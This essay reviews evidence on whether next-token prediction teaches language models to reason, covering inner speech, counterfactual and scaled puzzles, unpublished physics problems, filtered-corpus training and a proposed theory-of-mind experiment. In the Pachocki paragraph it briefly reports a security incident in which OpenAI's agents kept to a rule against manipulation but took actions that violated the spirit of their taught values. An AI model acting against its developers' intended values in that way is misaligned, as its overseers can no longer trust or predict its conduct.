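Many people have an inner monologue, but inner speech varies a great deal from person to person. This matters because the idea that a model needs an inner monologue to predict human text depends on people having one. In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan (2024) compared adults who reported a lot of inner speech with adults who reported little or none. The second group did worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of two pictured objects rhyme, but about as well at switching between tasks.

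Inner speech appears to help with some tasks, especially ones that depend on the sound of words, but people can do many others without it. People with little inner speech also write emails and essays. If readers can't tell from the text who has an inner voice, a model could predict that text without simulating one.

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue that language isn't the medium of thought. Some people lose nearly all their language after a stroke but can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what others believe. Brain scans of healthy people also show little activity in language areas during such tasks. This is strong evidence that adults can reason without language, but it doesn't show how much language helped them learn to reason.

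If Fedorenko and colleagues are right, a chain of thought is not much like human thinking. Today's reasoning models would in one way depend on language more than people do, since they lose much of their ability if they can't write out intermediate steps. The computation they do without writing may be closer to human thinking. When Lindsey's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, much of the computation used the same features in all three languages. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" changed the answer in every language. The model seems to work with a concept of smallness before producing a word in a particular language, although English still has some advantage as the default.

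### Two descriptions of the same machine

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people who call models mere predictors confuse the process that shaped a system with what it does when it solves a problem. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. Alexander draws on predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. On this theory, a child learns to add partly because addition helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". If the theory is right, brains and models both learned through prediction.

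This is a good answer to the claim that a model is "just a next-token predictor", because a simple training task can produce a complicated mechanism, as Othello-GPT's internal board also shows. It is weaker as an argument that models reason like people. Predictive coding is still a theory, and people also learn from action, pain and reward. Even if brains and models learned the same way, they could end up with different methods because their data and hardware differ. Alexander accepts that their algorithms will differ, but he also suggests that people and AIs both do "good, normal thinking" and gives carrying the one as an example. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't carry the one when it adds without writing out its steps.

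In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed" and says that its intelligence isn't directly comparable to ours. He argues that because it comes from a fundamentally different process, we can't assume it will extend human principles to new situations as a person would. In one security incident, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of the values OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

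Different origins can still lead to similar results. Octopuses and people separately evolved camera-like eyes because a lens that focuses light works well for both. The features for pre-eclampsia may be a similar case. Pachocki says that the models work through abstract concepts, so they could be "alien" and still think.

Alexander and Pachocki disagree less than their titles suggest. Alexander mostly asks whether a system trained on prediction can think, while Pachocki asks whether we can predict what it will do. For the second question, differences between how models and people reason matter even when both give the same answers on every familiar problem. For example, someone who had seen GPT-4 decode ciphers that shift letters by one and three places would reasonably, but wrongly, have trusted it with a shift of two.

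## What would show that a model reasons, and that prediction made it do so?

Researchers found GPT-4's trouble with the two-place cipher by slightly changing a familiar task and checking whether the model could still do it. Tests like this can show whether a model reasons, but not whether next-token prediction caused it to, because a finished model has also had later training. Researchers have to experiment on the training itself to find the cause.

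### Changing a familiar problem

In base nine the digits stop at 8, so 27 + 35 is 63 rather than 62. Seven plus five is twelve, which makes one nine with three left over. Someone who understands carrying can work this out after a short explanation. A model that has only memorized base-ten sums will answer 62.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) applied changes of this kind to 11 tasks and tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). The models did substantially worse on the altered versions, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning first. But they usually still beat chance, so they had learned something more general than the familiar answers.

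A model might also fail because it hasn't understood the new rule, so the researchers added separate comprehension checks. For base nine, for example, they could ask the model which number follows 8. GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did worse on the altered tasks, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test from Apple, made smaller changes. It swapped the names and numbers in school maths problems from GSM8K but kept the method for solving them the same. Models' scores fell when only the numbers changed, and fell much further when the problems included an irrelevant detail. In a problem about how many kiwis someone picked, some models subtracted the five that were smaller than average, although size doesn't affect the count.

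A drop like this shows that familiarity had been helping, but the model may still have been reasoning to some extent, since most people would also be slower and less accurate in base nine. Researchers need to give people the same altered test to tell how much of a drop is specific to models.

High scores on altered problems also become less informative once the problems are public. Hu and colleagues compare this to a multiplication program that adds every problem it fails to a look-up table, so its score keeps rising but it never learns to multiply. A better test is whether a skill carries over from one kind of situation to another. In the AGENT benchmark, a model may learn from scenes in which someone saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, and then be tested on a scene with a hole in a barrier rather than a bridge.

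### Making the puzzle bigger

Researchers can also make a puzzle larger without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Adding disks makes the solution longer but doesn't change the method.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used several puzzles of this kind to compare ordinary models with versions trained to write a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on the largest.

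The collapse looks like what we'd expect from a model that has run out of familiar patterns, but the scoring could also produce it. A tower of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake would solve a 7-disk tower 88% of the time, a 10-disk tower 36% of the time and a 13-disk tower 0.03% of the time, even though its accuracy per move stays the same.

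*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which its human co-author says Claude Opus mostly wrote, raises three more problems. Models can write only a limited number of tokens, and writing out the moves for a 15-disk tower would take about 164,000 at five tokens a move. Some of the puzzles had no solution, yet models lost marks for not solving them. The number of moves is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a long solution may follow one simple rule while a short one may require a search.

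These are good reasons to doubt that the collapse revealed a fundamental limit on reasoning. But an output limit can't explain why a model fails a puzzle with a short solution, and carrying out a long procedure without mistakes is useful in itself. A fairer test would use only solvable puzzles, score individual moves as well as whole solutions, and accept a program that prints the moves. The models tested date from 2025, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to where current models would fail.

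Zenil's sequence test also gets harder in steps. He told Nautilus that newer versions of some models did worse on it than their predecessors, which he attributes to developers optimizing for tests designed around people. If he is right, a falling score may reflect what developers chose to train for rather than a limit on what language models can learn.

### Asking for answers that nobody has published

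To rule out memorized answers, researchers can use problems whose answers have never been published. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 such problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web and run code, and 46 without the web.

Many of the problems are altered versions of published calculations. One is based on a paper about a kind of black hole in five dimensions, and the model has to find the answer in four. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to adapt the calculation. Astra solved the problem. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which is the mistake we'd expect from a model that was reciting.

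The best evidence against recall came from mistakes in the answer key. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first, but when the experts checked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers were right, so it can't have copied them from the experts.

Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leaks altogether, because some contributors used AI tools while working out their solutions. They also ran each system only once on each version of the test and graded only the final answers. The models have clearly memorized a great deal of physics, since losing web access made little difference to most scores even though some problems depend on detailed formulas from papers. But correctly adapting a memorized formula to a new case is still reasoning.

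Solving an open problem in mathematics is stronger evidence, because nobody had the answer. Chandra and colleagues mention two such problems that AI systems have solved: the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down, and the "dying percolation conjecture", about random networks. Both solutions have formal versions that a proof checker can verify, so neither recall nor a lucky guess can explain them.

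The ideas didn't always come from a human expert, either. Nautilus reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that the main breakthrough came from the model.

This is very strong evidence that current AI systems reason, but weak evidence about what prediction taught them, because the systems that solve such problems have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning. Zenil adds that these systems are no longer just language models, because developers have connected them to symbolic tools that follow explicit rules of logic. That makes it much harder to attribute their reasoning to next-token prediction, though it hardly matters to whether the whole system reasons.

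### Testing models before their later training

The most obvious way to remove the effect of later training is to test base models. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models on the 192 stories, including the one about Sean and his book, to separate the effect of size from that of post-training. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) used the same stories to test copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved at many points during pretraining.

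Rivière and colleagues found that only the OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters rose above chance overall, and only late in pretraining. The smallest OLMo 2 model stayed near chance despite its large training set. The Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text, all stayed near chance too. A large model and a large training set both seem to be necessary.

Even the two successful models got false-belief stories right only when the last sentence was about what the character "thinks". They scored below chance when it was only about where he goes to get the object. Post-training helped the 13-billion-parameter model most on these harder stories, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the finished model's score.

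Late in pretraining, the larger model suddenly got better at predicting where Sean goes when he hasn't seen the book move. At the same time, it got worse at predicting where he thinks the book is when he *has* seen it move. A growing preference for the book's original location would produce both changes, even if the model got no better at tracking what Sean knows.

Rivière and colleagues then asked about the character who moves the object and so always knows where it is. The model often predicted that she would look in the old place if the other character had been out of the room. It had learned to identify the object's location at the start and end of the story before it did well on false beliefs, which is the order we'd expect. But it couldn't reliably identify who had first placed the object.

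A base model's success shows that prediction on a particular set of texts was enough, but those texts may include material that someone wrote to teach reasoning. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) compared models trained on a trillion tokens with and without such material. The largest and most varied collection raised mathematics scores by 28.4% before any post-training. The models were still learning only to predict the next token at that stage, but we can infer little from their scores about what a model would learn from ordinary web pages.

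Researchers can control every stage of training at a smaller scale. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters that first learned to predict human chess games, then trained on artificial examples of written reasoning, and finally practised on puzzles with reinforcement learning. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, their pretraining loss predicted their final performance well. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. In chess, at least, good prediction seems to prepare a model to benefit from later training.

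### Taking one kind of text away

To test whether a kind of text teaches a skill, researchers can train two otherwise identical models and leave that text out of one model's training data. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls this filtered corpus training. Most examples so far concern grammar, which is easier to find in a text than reasoning.

English speakers can say "a beautiful five days", although "a five days" is wrong. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found 2,448 sentences with this pattern in a training set of 100 million words. They trained some models on the full set and others on a version that replaced those sentences with repeats of other sentences, keeping the number of tokens the same. On a test where guessing would score 6.25%, the models that had seen the pattern scored about 70%, and the models that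 had never seen it scored 47%.

The second group had apparently learned from related phrases. When Misra and Mahowald also removed sentences like "a few days is all we need", which treat a plural as a single amount, new examples of the pattern became 36.5% less likely on average. So a model that learns a skill without its most obvious source may still have learned it from other parts of the training text.

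Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for such sources without guessing in advance what they would be. For each of 15 points of grammar, they used influence functions, as Ruis and colleagues did, to find the 60,000 sentences that most helped a network but didn't contain the construction itself. Unlike Ruis's team, they then retrained the networks from scratch without those sentences. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

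Removing the influential sentences did more damage on all 15 points of grammar, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. It hardly affected unrelated points of grammar. A study of reasoning would need this kind of control, because a model may get worse simply from losing varied or well-written text.

When researchers remove one kind of training text, the text that replaces it also affects the results. Several studies had found that training on code improves reasoning. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) challenges this with models trained from scratch on a collection of 10 trillion tokens, with either code or mathematics left out. With the number of training tokens fixed, leaving out code improved mathematical performance. But the model trained without code was also trained on more of everything else, so the extra maths text could explain the improvement. *How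 Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) addresses this problem with two comparisons, one in which code replaces other text and one in which code is added without removing any.

Removal can also work on a larger scale. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual medical tokens, rather than whole documents, from the training data. The effect grew with model size, and the largest models performed in medicine as if they had been trained with a 7,000th of the computation. Reasoning will be harder to remove than medicine because it appears in texts on every subject, often without any words that mark it.

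### Keeping the text and changing the task

If a model learns to reason from a set of texts, the texts might be more responsible than next-token prediction. Researchers could test this by training two networks on the same texts, with the same starting parameters and the same amount of computation, but on different tasks. One network would predict the next token, while the other might fill in words hidden at random or judge whether two passages come from the same document.

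If the network that fills in hidden words also learned to reason, predicting from left to right wouldn't be essential. The result would still support the broader idea that prediction teaches reasoning, since filling in a hidden word is a kind of prediction. It would be a more serious challenge to that idea if the network that only matches passages learned just as much.

Nobody appears to have published a clean comparison of this kind for reasoning. Experiments that block the training signal from later tokens come close, but they test whether networks prepare for future tokens. Methods that reward a model for thinking before it predicts start with networks that have already had ordinary pretraining. *BOW* (2025), which trains models to reason about plausible next words, has the same limitation, because its models had already learned to follow instructions. The method concentrates on places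 in the text where reasoning should help. In a useful control, choosing the same number of places at random lowered average scores by only 0.26 points for one model and 1.08 for another, so most of the improvement came from something other than the choice of text.

### Measuring the loss where the skill matters

Branwen's example of a small improvement in prediction was learning that "Janelle" is more likely to be "she" than "he". In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) watched a model with 11.5 million parameters learn this rule and then lose it. After 925 training steps on web text, it chose the right pronoun after phrases like "Sue cried because" 94% of the time. By step 3,500 it almost always chose "he", although the training text still contained examples of the rule.

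The web text used "he" more often than "she", and the model's growing preference for the more common word had overridden the rule. Its average loss kept improving steadily, so the loss curve alone would not have revealed this failure.

Researchers therefore need to measure the loss on words that depend on the skill. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) left out one training collection at a time and measured the loss separately on code, mathematics and general knowledge. Leaving out a collection of educational web pages raised the loss most on all three. This is only a partial test, because a model can predict most words on a page of mathematics without doing any mathematics.

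The test text should also be new to the model, and one way to guarantee this is to train it only on old books and newspapers and test it on later text. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), a model with a 1913 cut-off had a loss of 1.235 bits per byte on text from before that date and 1.604 on later text. This 30% increase is little evidence about reasoning, because later writers also used new names and discussed new things. It would be more useful to compare the model's loss on words it could work out, such as the total on a 1950s shopping bill, with its loss on words it couldn't, such as the name of a 1950s film star.

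### Making predictions before the results are in

The claim that a lower loss led to a new skill is much more convincing if someone said in advance which skill would appear, at what loss and how they would measure it. It's easy to make that claim after a new model turns out to have both.

Li and Sreedhar did this on a small scale. Before looking at the relevant data, they recorded their measures, their thresholds and the results they expected. They predicted, for example, that a rule would disappear if they replaced enough of the evidence for it with evidence against it. In one test they changed "an" to "a" before words that begin with a vowel. As they changed more of the examples, accuracy fell steadily:

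| Share of examples changed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 96% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 67% | 49% |
| 75% | 29% |
| 90% | 13% |
| All | 0% |

Unrelated skills barely changed. A steady decline like this is better evidence of causation than a single comparison, because it is hard to explain as an accidental side effect of editing the text.

They also predicted that larger models would be better at keeping the pronoun rule. This held in the public Pythia models, where the smallest model lost the rule most completely and those with at least 410 million parameters kept it. Some of their other predictions failed, one by only 0.008, and they reported these failures too. But the Pythia models already existed, so a developer could run a stronger test by publishing test questions and a forecast before training its next model.

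### An experiment on theory of mind

Hu and colleagues suggest training some models on text that includes words such as "know" and "believe" and others on text without them, then testing the models' theory of mind. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, but the studies above show how one might work.

Removing those words wouldn't be enough. *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (2003) reports that three-year-olds got better at false-belief tasks after adults talked with them about deceptive objects, even though the adults used no words for mental states. Seeing the objects without the talk didn't help. A model might similarly learn about mistaken beliefs from a story in which a man searches the wrong drawer, even if the story never uses the word "thinks".

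The experiment would therefore need several versions of the same training text:

| Training text | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | Shows whether the model learns to track beliefs at all |
| No sentences about what people think, know or believe | Tests the effect of explicit talk about minds |
| No passages in which people act on mistaken beliefs | Tests the effect of stories and other examples |
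| Random passages removed, matched for length, genre and vocabulary | Shows how much damage any removal does |
| Complete, but with no training on words that depend on a mistaken belief | Tests the effect of having to predict those words |
| Complete, but with no training on an equal number of similar words | Shows how much damage any such gap does |

In the last two versions, the model still processes every passage, but the program leaves the chosen words out of the loss. These versions test the argument most directly, because they remove the training signal for predicting what mistaken people do but keep the stories about them.

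Other kinds of text should replace the missing passages to keep the total number of tokens equal. People would need to check samples to estimate how many relevant passages the filters missed. The models would probably need at least 7 billion parameters and trillions of training tokens, since Rivière and colleagues' smaller models had hardly any ability that removing passages could reduce. That makes the experiment expensive, especially if researchers repeat each run to see how much the results vary by chance.

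The test stories should be new and stay private until training ends. Trott and colleagues recommend covering more situations than the 12 in their own study. If a model is right about 70% of the time and each scenario counts once, the standard error is about 13 percentage points with 12 scenarios and 2.6 with 300. Some stories should involve things other than moved objects, such as a cancelled train or an email sent to the wrong person. The test should also ask where the object really is, who moved it and where that person will look, to check that the model has followed the story.

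Each scenario needs one version in which Sean sees the book move from the box to the basket and one in which he doesn't. The measure is how much this changes the model's expectations:

$$s = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{box} \mid \text{unseen})}{p(\text{basket} \mid \text{unseen})} - \log_2 \frac{p(\text{box} \mid \text{seen})}{p(\text{basket} \mid \text{seen})}$$

Suppose a model assigns "box" a probability of 60% and "basket" 15% when Sean hasn't seen the move, and 20% and 40% when he has. Then $s$ is $2 - (-1) = 3$ bits. If a model favours "box", or favours the old location whenever the text contains "thinks", that bias adds the same amount to both terms and cancels out. This avoids the ambiguity in the late improvement that Rivière and colleagues observed.

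If $s$ stayed near zero for the model trained on the complete text, or rose above zero only for moved objects, that would count against the learning claim, but only at the scale tested. If leaving belief-dependent words out of the loss did no more harm than leaving out similar words, that would challenge the usual explanation of how models learn the skill, because the model must have learned to track beliefs from something other than predicting belief-dependent words.

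A failure by any of these models wouldn't refute the requirement claim, which concerns a near-perfect predictor. To test that claim, researchers would have to study the text itself. They could take passages from novels, correspondence and news reports, pick words that seem to depend on someone's mistaken belief, and ask people to guess them, as Shannon did with letters of the alphabet. For half the readers, they would blank out every clue about who saw or heard what. If those readers guessed as well as the others, tracking beliefs would be of little use for predicting real text, and the requirement claim would lose its main support.

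The likeness claim could be false even if $s$ were high. Anna moves the book herself, so she knows where it is whether or not Sean is in the room. If Sean's absence made a model expect Anna to look in the old place, and people who took the same test didn't make that mistake, the model would be tracking beliefs differently from people. Researchers could also change the model's internal record of whether Sean saw the move, and check whether its predictions about Sean change while its predictions about Anna stay the same.

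Good results on both checks still wouldn't prove that models and people use the same method. Hu and colleagues propose comparing a network's computation with psychologists' theories of how people work out what others believe and want. One theory is that people have a model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and work backwards from what someone does. Another is that people imagine what they would do in the same position, and a third is that they go straight from visible cues to a conclusion. Psychologists haven't settled which is right, so a network that doesn't work backwards from actions might still be using the same method as people.
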